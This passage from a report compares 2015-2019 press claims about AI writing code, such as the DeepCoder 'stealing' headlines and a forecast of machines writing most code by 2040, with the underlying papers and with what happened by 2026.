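# Press claims about AI from 2015 to 2019, checked against the papers and against what followed

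## How the claims were chosen and how they are checked

Between about 2015 and 2019, newspapers, magazines and technology sites said that artificial intelligence had learned to write its own code, could design better AI than people could, had taught itself without human help, and would soon take a large share of jobs. Most of these stories were based on a document that anyone can still look up, such as a research paper or a survey of experts. This report compares the stories with those documents and with what had happened by December 2026.

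A typical example is *AI learns to write its own code by stealing from other programs*, a story that the news site PanARMENIAN.Net ran on 28 February 2017 about DeepCoder, a system from Microsoft and the University of Cambridge. A reader could fairly ask whether the headline describes what the researchers did, and whether computers later came to write their own software, as it seems to imply they would. The two answers can differ, because a journalist can misreport an experiment and still lead readers to expect something that does happen, or the reverse.

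### From the paper to the headline

A claim about AI usually starts in a paper, which the researchers often post online months before a conference or journal accepts it. Their university or company may then issue a press release or a blog post. A journalist writes the first story from the release, the paper and sometimes an interview. Editors cut the story, and someone, often not the journalist, writes the headline. Other outlets then rewrite the story, often without going back to the paper. The PanARMENIAN story credits Wired for the news and New Scientist for the first report, so its readers were two publications removed from the research. In *Stop saying DeepCoder steals code from StackOverflow*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity compares the process to the children's game of telephone, because a harmless simplification in one article becomes a fact in the next and the limits mentioned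 in early articles drop out.

The best measurements of exaggeration come from health news, and they suggest that it often starts in the press release, before a journalist writes the story. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 news stories, and graded how strongly each text put the same finding. For claims about causes they used a seven-point scale, on which "linked to" ranks below "might increase", which ranks below "increases". A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the release overstated the cause, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release kept to the paper. For conclusions about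 humans drawn from animal studies, the figures were 86 and 10 percent.

These figures show only an association, since a press officer and a reporter may exaggerate the same finding for the same reasons. They also come from health news, not AI news. But *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that other research has also found that press releases tend to sensationalise the science, and Sumner's group found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage. Sumner told Science News, for *This study of hype in press releases will change journalism*, that newsroom pressures such as competition and lack of time can let an exaggeration through uncorrected.

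In AI, the exaggeration can also begin before the press office is involved. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) puts much of the responsibility on researchers and developers, who are funded by private investors who expect quick returns and so have reason to exaggerate how new and how fast their work is. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and wanted to use the results in its marketing. A paper is therefore only a baseline for judging the press story about it, and may itself be wrong.

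### What the technical words mean

*NLP Meets the World* (2025), a guide for language researchers who talk to the news media, lists "cognitive terminology" as one of the main difficulties. Most readers, for example, understand "learn" more broadly than researchers in this field do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights together determine the network's output. During training, the network processes many examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, but people choose the data, the network's design and the measure of error, so any system that "learned" still depends on a good deal of human work.

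Program synthesis means producing a program automatically from a specification, which may be a description in words or a set of sample inputs and outputs. A program can match every sample the user supplied and still do something the user didn't intend. For example, if the samples turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4, a program that doubles the number fits both, and so does one that squares it. The user would need to add another sample, such as 3 into 6, to show that doubling is intended.

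In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A program that plays a board game might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training then makes the moves that tended to precede wins more likely. The program can learn without demonstrations of good play, but people still have to supply the rules of the game and decide what earns a reward.

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT brought such models to the general public in late 2022, after all the stories in this report had been published. Some of the outcomes therefore depend on a kind of system that the original articles did not describe. An outcome counts whichever technique produced it, because someone who read in 2017 that AI would write software was expecting software and hardly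 cared about the method.

### The reporting gap and the forecast gap

In this report, a press claim is a headline or a statement in a news story about what an AI system did or what AI will do, together with the source it reports. Each of the two questions from the beginning has its own measure.

The reporting gap is the difference between the claim in a news story and the claim in its source, judged by comparing their wording. If a paper describes a program that solved 60 of 100 short exercises, the headline "AI solves simple coding exercises" leaves almost no gap, while "AI can now do a programmer's job" leaves a wide one. A story that accurately repeats a paper's exaggerated claim has no reporting gap but may still be quite wrong.

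The forecast gap is a number:

forecast gap = year the outcome arrived − year the claim gave or implied

In an invented example, a claim from 2016 gave 2020 as the date for a machine that arrived in 2025. The gap is 2025 − 2020, or plus five years, and a positive gap means the claim was too early. If the claim had given 2035, the gap would have been minus ten years, and the claim too late.

Some predicted outcomes have not happened yet. If a machine promised for 2020 still did not exist in December 2026, the gap is at least plus six years and growing. If the machine was promised for 2040, the gap can be computed by 2026 only if it arrived early, so forecasts this distant can produce only negative gaps. Averaging them with the gaps for short-range promises would therefore not give the press's typical error.

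A five-year error matters more in a short-range forecast than in a long-range one. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) describes a published test that counts a forecast as successful if the event falls within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. The invented claim looked four years ahead, so the test allows it an error of 1.2 years, and it fails by a wide margin. A forecast made in 2016 for 2046 would be allowed an error of nine years, so it could miss by five and still pass. Under this test, 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with only 14 percent of longer ones.

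Kott and Perconti scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. Their rule was more lenient than the one behind the 14 percent figure, since a forecast counted if the technology was ready at any time up to 2020, and partial credit was allowed. The two sets of forecasts were also not the same, so the rule cannot explain the whole difference between 14 and 76 percent. An accuracy figure means little without its scoring rule, so this report gives each forecast gap in years, with a plus or minus sign, and sets no threshold for counting a forecast as accurate.

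### Headlines without a date

Many headlines give no year. "AI learns to write its own code" is in the present tense and makes no explicit forecast, but most readers would still take it to imply one. Such headlines therefore need an implied forecast, a sentence stating what an ordinary reader would have expected and roughly when. It is written down before anyone scores the outcome. For that headline it might be "Within a few years, people who cannot program will get working software from a computer by telling it what they want." If the wording supports only a range of years, the gap between the implied date and the arrival is also a range. For example, an implied date between 2018 and 2022 and an arrival in 2025 would give a gap of plus three to plus seven years.

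Kott and Perconti similarly cut qualifiers such as "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made", turned each forecast into a flat assertion that the technology would be available by 2020, and threw out statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information". *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) illustrates the problem with leaving vague wording in, using a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

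The procedure has two weaknesses. First, cutting the qualifiers makes a cautious person look bold. When a researcher wrote "may" and a newspaper printed "will", the lost caution counts as part of the reporting gap, and the forecast is the newspaper's. Second, anyone who writes an implied forecast in 2026 for a 2017 headline already knows roughly how things turned out. Writing the forecast down first only partly protects against hindsight, but it lets readers see the forecast and reject it.

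### Capability, use and employment

Three outcomes need to be kept separate: a system can do a task, people widely use it for the task, and employers pay fewer people to do the task. Headline writers easily slip from the first to the last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and adoption, each with its own timescale. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, but the distinction doesn't depend on that forecast.

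Cash machines show how far apart the dates can be. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), in figures reprinted by ATM Marketplace, reports that the machines cut the number of tellers in an average American urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. Together, the two changes (0.65 × 1.43) put total teller jobs at about 93 percent of the starting figure, compared with 65 percent if the number of branches had stayed the same. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, writes that teller employment in the United States held broadly steady until 2010 and then fell, largely because mobile banking removed the need to visit a branch. A newspaper that announced the end of the bank teller in 1985 would have been right about the machine and its spread, but wrong about the jobs for a quarter of a century.

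Data on current AI show the same gap between capability and use. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published a study that put 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations within the theoretical reach of language models. Actual use of Claude covered 33 percent. The study found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations, though hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations seemed to have slowed, by an amount that was barely statistically significant. Both percentages are inexact, because the first relies on ratings from 2023, when models were much weaker, and the second leaves out every competitor's product. But the gap is too wide for such corrections to close.

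Kott and Perconti recommend scoring readiness alone because adoption also depends on markets and competitors. That suits an army planning its research, but it is not much help to a truck driver who has read that the job will vanish. A press claim that extends to jobs can therefore have three forecast gaps, which may differ in sign.

### Which claims qualify, and what the sample cannot show

The sample consists of claims that circulated widely between 2015 and 2019, that can be traced to a paper, a survey, a report or a named person's public statement, and that events up to December 2026 settle at least in part. The claims concern program synthesis, systems that supposedly learned on their own, and the future of jobs, including those of drivers and doctors.

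The claims cover software, games, physical machines and employment, and there is some reason to expect different results for each. In Kott and Perconti's data, forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment averaged 0.65. They cite an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80 percent of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of the rest.

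The rule does not produce a fair cross-section of the coverage. Nobody can work out from a collection of famous headlines what share of AI stories exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues could give percentages because they began with every relevant press release from 20 universities in a single year. People also pass on absurd headlines, first because they are alarming and years later because they are funny, and forget the sober articles. Muehlhauser complains of the same habit in arguments about forecasting, where authors who believe in it list a few predictions that came true and sceptics list a few that failed. Selective memory can also distort the record of a whole period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that people commonly exaggerate how much hype surrounded AI in the 1950s, when it came from a few prominent voices and others, such as the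 mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more careful.

Because the sample is a list of predictions, it also leaves out developments that nobody predicted, a limitation Kott and Perconti acknowledge in their own study. If AI systems in 2026 do something important that no widely read story from 2015 to 2019 predicted, the sample has no entry for it, even though it would be the strongest evidence that the press expected too little.

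## DeepCoder, the program said to write code by stealing it

In February 2017, the British magazine New Scientist published the headline *AI learns to write its own code by stealing from other programs*, and PanARMENIAN copied it word for word a few days later. Microsoft and Cambridge researchers had posted the DeepCoder paper in November 2016, but reporters took it up only after one of the year's largest AI conferences had accepted it. The paper describes a system that looks for very short programs that turn one list of whole numbers into another. The system tries out combinations of functions that the researchers defined themselves, and it doesn't use anyone else's code.

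### How "piecing together" became looting

Much of the confusion goes back to two sentences in the New Scientist article, which Boing Boing reprinted in *AI learns to write code the old-fashioned way* (the headline continues "stealing!"). One explained program synthesis as "piecing together lines of code taken from existing software". The other said DeepCoder searched databases of source code for useful fragments. Smerity (Stephen Merity, then a researcher at the software company Salesforce) excuses both as simplifications for a general audience and blames the retellings. That seems too kind, since there was no such database and New Scientist's own headline already said "stealing".

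The retellings quickly made the story less accurate, though. On 22 February, SiliconANGLE's *New AI shows even programmers are not safe from automation* (2017) said DeepCoder worked by "simply cutting and pasting code". It also credited the work to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead of Cambridge, probably because New Scientist had quoted an MIT professor, Armando Solar-Lezama. A day later, The Next Web's *Microsoft's new AI sucks at coding* (2017) compared the method to looking up a problem on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and pasting in whatever might work. The writer was half joking and conceded in the next sentence that DeepCoder was much more sophisticated.

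The joke was soon taken seriously. On the same day, *Microsoft Research Developing An AI To Put Coders Out of a Job* (jmcbain, 2017), a post on the discussion site Slashdot, quoted another outlet's description of a system that would "search through a massive database of code snippets". Within hours a commenter dismissed DeepCoder as "copy pasting junk from Stackoverflow" and said it couldn't even handle division. It can divide, but only by 2, 3 and 4. The commenter may not have got the idea from The Next Web, since programmers joke about Stack Overflow all the time.

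Later coverage used stronger verbs. Smerity collected headlines in which Microsoft's AI was "looting other software" or "stealing bits of code", and DNA India described it as "plagiarizing". Williams, in *Microsoft DeepCoder AI Produces Its Own Code By Ripping Off Existing Software*, suggested that such a system might one day repair insecure applications with good code from others. TechCrunch wrote that DeepCoder had "been used to complete programming competitions". packwolf (2017), in *Deepcoder*, quoted that claim on the contest site Codeforces and asked whether anybody there knew what the system could really do.

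Many of these stories were right about the scale of the achievement but wrong about where the code came from. SiliconANGLE reported that DeepCoder could solve only the simplest contest problems, The Next Web put the limit at around five lines of code, and Williams thought the program was unlikely to put many coders out of work.

The news site Quartz published a correction, which survives on Nextgov as *Microsoft's AI is Learning to Write Code by Itself, Not Steal It*. Quartz denied that DeepCoder steals code, pastes it from existing software or searches the internet, and quoted Marc Brockschmidt, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the system searches "all possible programs you could write with this language". But Quartz wrongly said that the problems included descriptions, which DeepCoder never received.

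The false claim that DeepCoder stole code persisted after it had been corrected. In the spring of 2017, Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, published *Software Synthesis Learns By Example*. The article quoted Brockschmidt explaining that the team had found no suitable collection of programs to learn from and so had generated its own, but the line under the headline described a system that would "search a database of code snippets". Alexander Gaunt, a colleague of Brockschmidt's, said in the same article that DeepCoder "learns from the programs it sees". A reporter who didn't know that the researchers' own computer had produced those programs could easily take that to mean copying.

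### What the system did

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that is given five pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for a program that turns each input into its output. Full programming languages allow far too many programs to search, so the researchers designed a small language. It has 15 functions, such as SORT, REVERSE and SUM, and 19 small operations that plug into some of them, such as "times four" or "is negative", though the paper counts all 34 as functions. A program is a sequence of steps, with no way to write a loop or a branch, although functions such as SORT loop internally.

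To make the training data, a computer listed possible programs in the same language and threw out those with a pointless step or a shorter equivalent. It then generated suitable inputs for the remaining programs and ran them to get the outputs. This can yield millions of training examples without using anyone's software. A fairly small neural network, with three layers of 256 units, learned from these examples to estimate from five input-output pairs how likely the program that produced them was to contain each of the 34 functions.

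In the paper's own example the input is a list of twelve numbers and the output a list of five:

| Step | List after the step |
|---|---|
| Input | −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 |
| FILTER (keep the negatives) | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
| MAP (multiply each by 4) | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| SORT (smallest first) | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| REVERSE | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

The system receives only the first and last rows, plus four more pairs like them. Anyone comparing the two lists will soon notice that the output numbers are all negative, divisible by four and in descending order, and that each is a multiple of a number in the input. The network learns to recognise such patterns, so it will rate FILTER, MAP, SORT, REVERSE and "times four" as likely, and SUM, which would return a single number, as unlikely.

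A conventional search, not the network, writes the program. It builds candidate programs, runs them on the five inputs and compares the results with the five outputs. In one version, which the paper calls "sort and add", the search begins with only the functions that the network rates most likely. If no combination works, it adds the next most likely function and starts again. Under the paper's rough assumption, search time grows as the number of available functions raised to the power of the program's length. The example has four steps and needs six of the 34 functions (counting "is negative" and "times four"), so a search limited to those six would take 6⁴, or 1,296, units of time, compared with 34⁴, or about 1.3 million, for the whole language.

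For the first experiment, Balog and colleagues used 500 test programs of three steps each, from a space of about two million. They checked that every test program behaved differently from every training program on at least one input, so the system could not succeed by recalling an answer. Then they ran several search methods with and without the network. The versions without it still used the overall frequency of each function, so the difference measures how much the network's use of the examples helped. The table gives the time limit per task that each method needed to solve a given share of the 500. λ² and Sketch are existing synthesis tools, and Solar-Lezama created Sketch.

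| Search method | Share solved | Without the network | With the network | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 20% | 41 ms | 2.7 ms | 15.2× |
| Depth-first search | 60% | 314 ms | 110 ms | 2.9× |
| Sort and add | 20% | 80 ms | 1.3 ms | 62.2× |
| Sort and add | 60% | 861 ms | 27 ms | 31.5× |
| λ² | 20% | 18.9 s | 0.23 s | 80.4× |
| λ² | 60% | 84.2 s | 13.5 s | 6.2× |
| Sketch | 20% | over 1,000 s | 2.13 s | over 467× |
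| Sketch | 40% | over 1,000 s | 455 s | over 2.2× |

The press missed the third column, which shows that depth-first search without any neural network found 60 percent of these programs within a third of a second each. Computers could already write programs of this kind, and DeepCoder made them faster at it, mostly on the easier part of the test set.

Speed matters more as programs get longer. The second experiment used 100 five-step programs, drawn from about ten billion possible ones. The researchers' fastest search tries about three million programs a second, so it could try every three-step program in less than a second but would need almost an hour to try every five-step program. Although trained only on four-step programs, the network still made the search much faster. Without the network, the search method called "sort and add" twice reached the cut-off of 10,000 seconds.

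The link to programming contests is weaker than the coverage suggested. The paper lists nine programs inspired by simple contest tasks. In one, you need to find the least you can spend to buy a painting for each of your *k* friends. The program sorts the prices and adds up the first *k*, so with two friends and prices of 3, 5, 4, 7 and 5, the answer is 7. DeepCoder received only the numbers, not the story about friends and paintings, which was included for human readers.

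Balog and colleagues acknowledged that their problems were simpler than most contest problems, that many others need algorithms beyond the system's reach, and that the language would have to allow loops. They added that their five examples, with numbers as large as 256, were probably more informative than those a contest would supply. The headline phrase "stealing from other programs" is very far from what the paper describes.

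### Describing a program and having it built

The headline implied that people who can't program would soon get software by asking for it, and that forecast has proved more accurate than the headline's description of the research. ZME Science attributed a similar hope to one of the researchers, Brockschmidt, who reportedly said the system could allow "non-coders to simply describe an idea for a program" and have it built. The paper mentions descriptions in ordinary language only as future work.

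Research close to DeepCoder's method advanced in small steps. *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018) reported a sizeable improvement on the same kind of task. In 2019 MIT described SketchAdapt, a system that could write correct four-line list programs after training on three-line ones. It did this better than a program modelled on DeepCoder.

The advance that mattered to non-programmers came from large language models. In 2021 OpenAI announced Codex, a version of its language model GPT-3 further trained on source code, which turned plain English instructions into code. It was the first model behind GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. By February 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a project in ordinary language and letting a model write it, often without reading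 the code closely. That April OpenAI released a coding agent, also named Codex, which had more than two million weekly users by March 2026.

If the hope came true in 2025, the gap from the implied dates of 2018 to 2022 is plus three to plus seven years. One could argue for 2021 if a short function is enough, which would make the gap minus one to plus three years. The later date seems fairer, because a person who cannot program has little use for a function that a programmer still has to build into something.

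Several Slashdot readers objected in 2017 that customers don't know what they want, and that a specification precise enough for a machine is itself a program. This was a better objection than the one about division, and a strong one against DeepCoder, whose user had to express a wish as five pairs of numbers. It is weaker against a system whose output the user can try out and criticize in plain English, since customers have always dealt with human programmers in much the same way. But a user who can't read the code will only find the faults that show up when the program runs.

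### "Not any time soon"

Smerity also predicted in 2017 that bots would not fill programming contests with their solutions "any time soon", and he gave two reasons. First, somebody has to write out all the input-output pairs, and anyone able to do that could probably learn to program. Second, a program that fits every example may still be wrong.

Five years later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaCode, a program that solves programming contest problems. Slashdot's *AI Learns To Write Computer Code In 'Stunning' Advance* quotes the journal Science on the method. Researchers fed a language model many gigabytes of code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and then trained it on thousands of contest problems to turn descriptions into programs. It performed at roughly the level of a human competitor. AlphaCode could read the problem, which removed the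 first of Smerity's obstacles.

AI systems then improved quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal in 2024 and finished ahead of all but five of 330 contestants in 2025. At the 2025 world finals for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10, by Google's own account as quoted by Willison (2025). But that year the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the finals of the Japanese contest AtCoder, in the division for open-ended optimisation problems.

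In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers had picked an optimisation problem for one division that was meant to favour humans, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the other division, which asks for exact solutions, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder reports that OpenAI scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300.

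At the school olympiad in August, Xu Qiwen of China came first among nearly 400 contestants with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chip maker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the same problems. The system ran unofficially, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

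Programs took five years from Smerity's "not any time soon" to match a middling contestant and about nine to beat everybody. The phrase was sound advice for the next two or three years. It would have badly misled a teenager who took it to cover a working lifetime, though Smerity did not say that.

### What the later systems owe to DeepCoder

The leading code-writing systems of 2026 use little of DeepCoder's method. If anything, they resemble an alternative that Balog and colleagues tried and set aside, in which they trained a network to write out the whole program piece by piece. They found that it was competitive with the other techniques only for programs of one or two steps, but added that a more sophisticated network or training procedure might do better. Large language models also write programs piece by piece, after vastly more training.

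Trying many programs and testing them is one part of DeepCoder's approach that has survived. NVIDIA's basic method, before the changes it made for the 2026 contest, generates up to 200 candidate solutions to a problem, picks ten that differ from one another, submits them and uses the scores to write the next batch, for up to five rounds. On the 2025 olympiad problems, this raised the larger model's average from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. But Ficek and colleagues trace their large-scale sampling to AlphaCode and its successors. DeepCoder also ran through millions of guesses a second, whereas a language model writes a few hundred, each far more likely to be right.

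The later systems also revived the charge of theft, this time with some basis. Copilot's model learned from other people's code, including code uploaded to GitHub. Like other language models, it can reproduce passages from its training data, although it doesn't look them up in a database when it answers. In November 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that Copilot repeats open-source code without the author's name and the licence terms, although most open-source licences require both. They did not sue for copyright infringement as such.

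In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright information, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. A claim for breach of the licences survived. The programmers appealed the question of whether the law requires an identical copy, and the appeal was still pending in 2025 before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

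## The forecast that machines would write most code by 2040

In December 2017, ten months after the headlines about DeepCoder stealing code, the British trade publication Computing published *AI will replace coders by 2040, warn academics*. The academics were four researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy. Unlike the DeepCoder headlines, this one gives a year. It also combines two forecasts, one about who will write code and one about who will have a job, and they have turned out very differently.

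In *Will humans even write code in 2040*, Billings, McCaskey and colleagues (2017) were mainly interested in hardware. They expected scientific computers to combine more and more kinds of processor, which would make them hard for people to program. Their short paper begins with one researcher asking another how warm a cup of coffee will be after ten minutes. The second researcher has to work out what the question leaves unsaid, recognise a standard problem about heat and write a program that calculates the answer. The paper suggests that by 2040 the answer to whether the second researcher has to be human "might very well be no".

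### What Computing added

The abstract makes a bolder claim, that "machines, instead of humans, will write most of their own code by 2040". But the paper ends with a scenario in which machines are "writing code under human direction", and it doesn't discuss how many programmers would still have work.

*Computing* wrote that humans were at risk of being "chucked on the scrapheap" and that by 2040 AI would write better code than "the best human coders", and faster. The closest passage in the paper raises "the possibility" that machines might find solutions or fix problems "far better than humans". It gives no date and makes no comparison with the best programmers.

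Computing also called the academics "certain". That description fits the abstract, which uses "will", but not the introduction, which uses "might". Billings and colleagues were partly responsible for the overconfidence, because they also took it as settled that machine-written code would become common and asked only what scientists should do about it.

Computing made the paper sound less alarming by omitting a condition. It quoted the researchers as saying that coders "may find that they spend more time using auto-complete" than writing new lines, and took this to mean that AI would help programmers. In the paper, the sentence begins "If humans do need to write some of the code", so it describes only the work that might be left for people.

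Press coverage was close to the paper on the share of code that machines would write, but it also made claims about jobs, which the paper does not discuss.

### Where the year 2040 came from

The paper gives no method for arriving at 2040. It contains no expert survey, no extrapolated trend and no estimate of how much code machines were already writing in 2017. Instead, it lists existing technologies and argues that they would improve and combine. These include a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency; tools that generate a user interface from a description of the data; and autocomplete in code editors. Such a list may persuade a reader that machines will eventually write most code, but it gives no reason to choose 2040 over 2025 or 2080.

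The paper also lists DeepCoder as a system that uses machine learning "to produce executable code". DeepCoder did produce programs, but they consisted of only a few list-processing steps. The paper describes AutoML the same way, citing an academic project on automated algorithm design rather than the Google project of that name.

The paper suggested that machine-written code might be as common by 2040 as self-driving cars would be "in the next couple of years". Self-driving cars were not common by 2020, so the forecast was much too early about cars, and it proved much too late about code. Kott and Perconti found a similar difference between physical equipment and information processing in military forecasts.

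The paper relies on "early results from Facebook" for the idea that machines might develop more efficient languages of their own. Its reference is to a July 2017 article on the design site of the magazine Fast Company, headlined *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?*, rather than to Facebook's research. Computing then told its readers that the scientists had "explored research from Facebook", which indicated that computers would one day negotiate their own requirements. The scientists had only cited one magazine story in one sentence. Within six months, a press claim had been used to support an expert forecast and then reported in the press as a research finding.

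The forecast came only partly from newspapers. For DeepCoder, Billings and colleagues cited the original paper, and they work with code-generating tools themselves. But Computing's readers had no way of knowing that the warning from "academics" was informed guesswork, or that some of it came from other journalists.

### Who writes the code now

The paper's forecast can be restated as a testable claim that by 2040 machines will write more than half of new code and people will direct them. Testing it is difficult because every published figure covers only part of the world's code.

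The most careful estimate comes from public code. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to distinguish human-written from AI-written code. Their human examples were mostly functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) from 2018, before capable language models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given a random function of each kind, the program rates the AI one as more likely to be machine-written about 96 percent of the time.

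They then ran it on 31 million Python functions from open-source projects on GitHub. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1 percent of the functions from contributors in the United States, compared with 24.3 percent in Germany and 11.7 percent in China. Among Americans, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41 percent of their code and the most experienced users for 28 percent. These figures are two years old and may not hold for other programming languages or for companies' private code.

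Researchers can now also look for direct traces of AI in code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, explain that older assistants, such as the original GitHub Copilot, leave almost no sign in the finished code. Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, often do leave signs, such as listing themselves as co-author of a change. Between 15 and 20 percent of GitHub projects had adopted agents to some extent in 2025, and Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late that year. These figures count a project whether an agent wrote one file or all of them, so they measure how widely agents are used rather than how much code they write.

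Companies publish higher figures. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn and 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google counts only code that its engineers have approved, but it has not explained how it measures the share. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues point out that the rise from 25 to 75 percent could mean three times as much AI-written code or a looser definition of "AI-generated".

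Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) cites the company's stock-market prospectus for a figure of over 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026. Some or all of the apparent rise since May may come from counting different things. The prospectus does not define "contribution", and the company's leaders were already estimating more than 90 percent earlier in the year if they included scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026).

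Google and Anthropic sell AI models, and their programmers are hardly typical. No one has measured the share across the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and the best substitutes are surveys in which programmers estimate their own use. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 1,149 technology professionals estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47 percent from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. "Significantly assisted" covers much code that a person largely wrote, and people who answer such surveys probably use AI more than those who don't.

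Machines were therefore writing more than half of the code at some leading AI companies by 2025 or early 2026, 14 or 15 years before the forecast date. The surveys suggest that the share across the whole industry is still somewhat below half. If it passes half in 2028, that will be 12 years early. The 30 percent test that Kott and Perconti describe would accept any year from 2033 to 2047, so the forecast would pass only if the rest of the industry took at least another six years to pass half.

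So far, Billings and colleagues have been right that people would still direct the work. Pichai describes engineers supervising teams of AI agents, and engineers at Anthropic mostly direct and review the work. An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not personally written any code for about five months.

### Why lines of code exaggerate

None of these shares measures how much more software gets built. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and an agent starts adding another 900. AI's share is now 90 percent and the total has risen tenfold, although the programmer writes as much as before. Whether anyone is better off depends on what the 900 lines do. They might add a feature customers have wanted for years, or they might be a clumsy version of something an expert would have written in 50 lines.

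Anthropic likewise calls its own figure for code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Montoro reports that, according to the prospectus, the volume of code per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 level. The increase from eight times to more than 45 times within a few months is not good evidence that the engineers became more than five times as productive.

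There is also good reason to distrust people's own estimates. Michels and colleagues describe a trial by the evaluation group METR, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. In a field experiment with 4,867 programmers at three organisations, AI tools increased the number of tasks completed each week by 26 percent. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the people, tasks and tools were different. Michels and colleagues suspect that AI helps most with new code and least with old, complicated code, though no study has tested this directly. Today's agents are far better than the tools in either experiment, so neither result is a good guide to the size of the gain in 2026.

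People also have to check the code that machines write. The analytics company Faros AI, whose data on 22,000 programmers Michels and colleagues cite, found that completed tasks rose 33.7 percent, while bugs per programmer rose 54 percent and time spent on review rose 441 percent. Faros has an interest in such findings because it sells software to engineering managers. But Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar obstacle in records from 718 firms. AI raised programmers' productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or to employment. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision.

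Daniotti and colleagues found that a programmer who moved to 30 percent AI-written code submitted 2.4 percent more changes. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.6 percent from the same project. Both increases are much smaller than the share of code that AI wrote, though the number of changes is a crude measure of output.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

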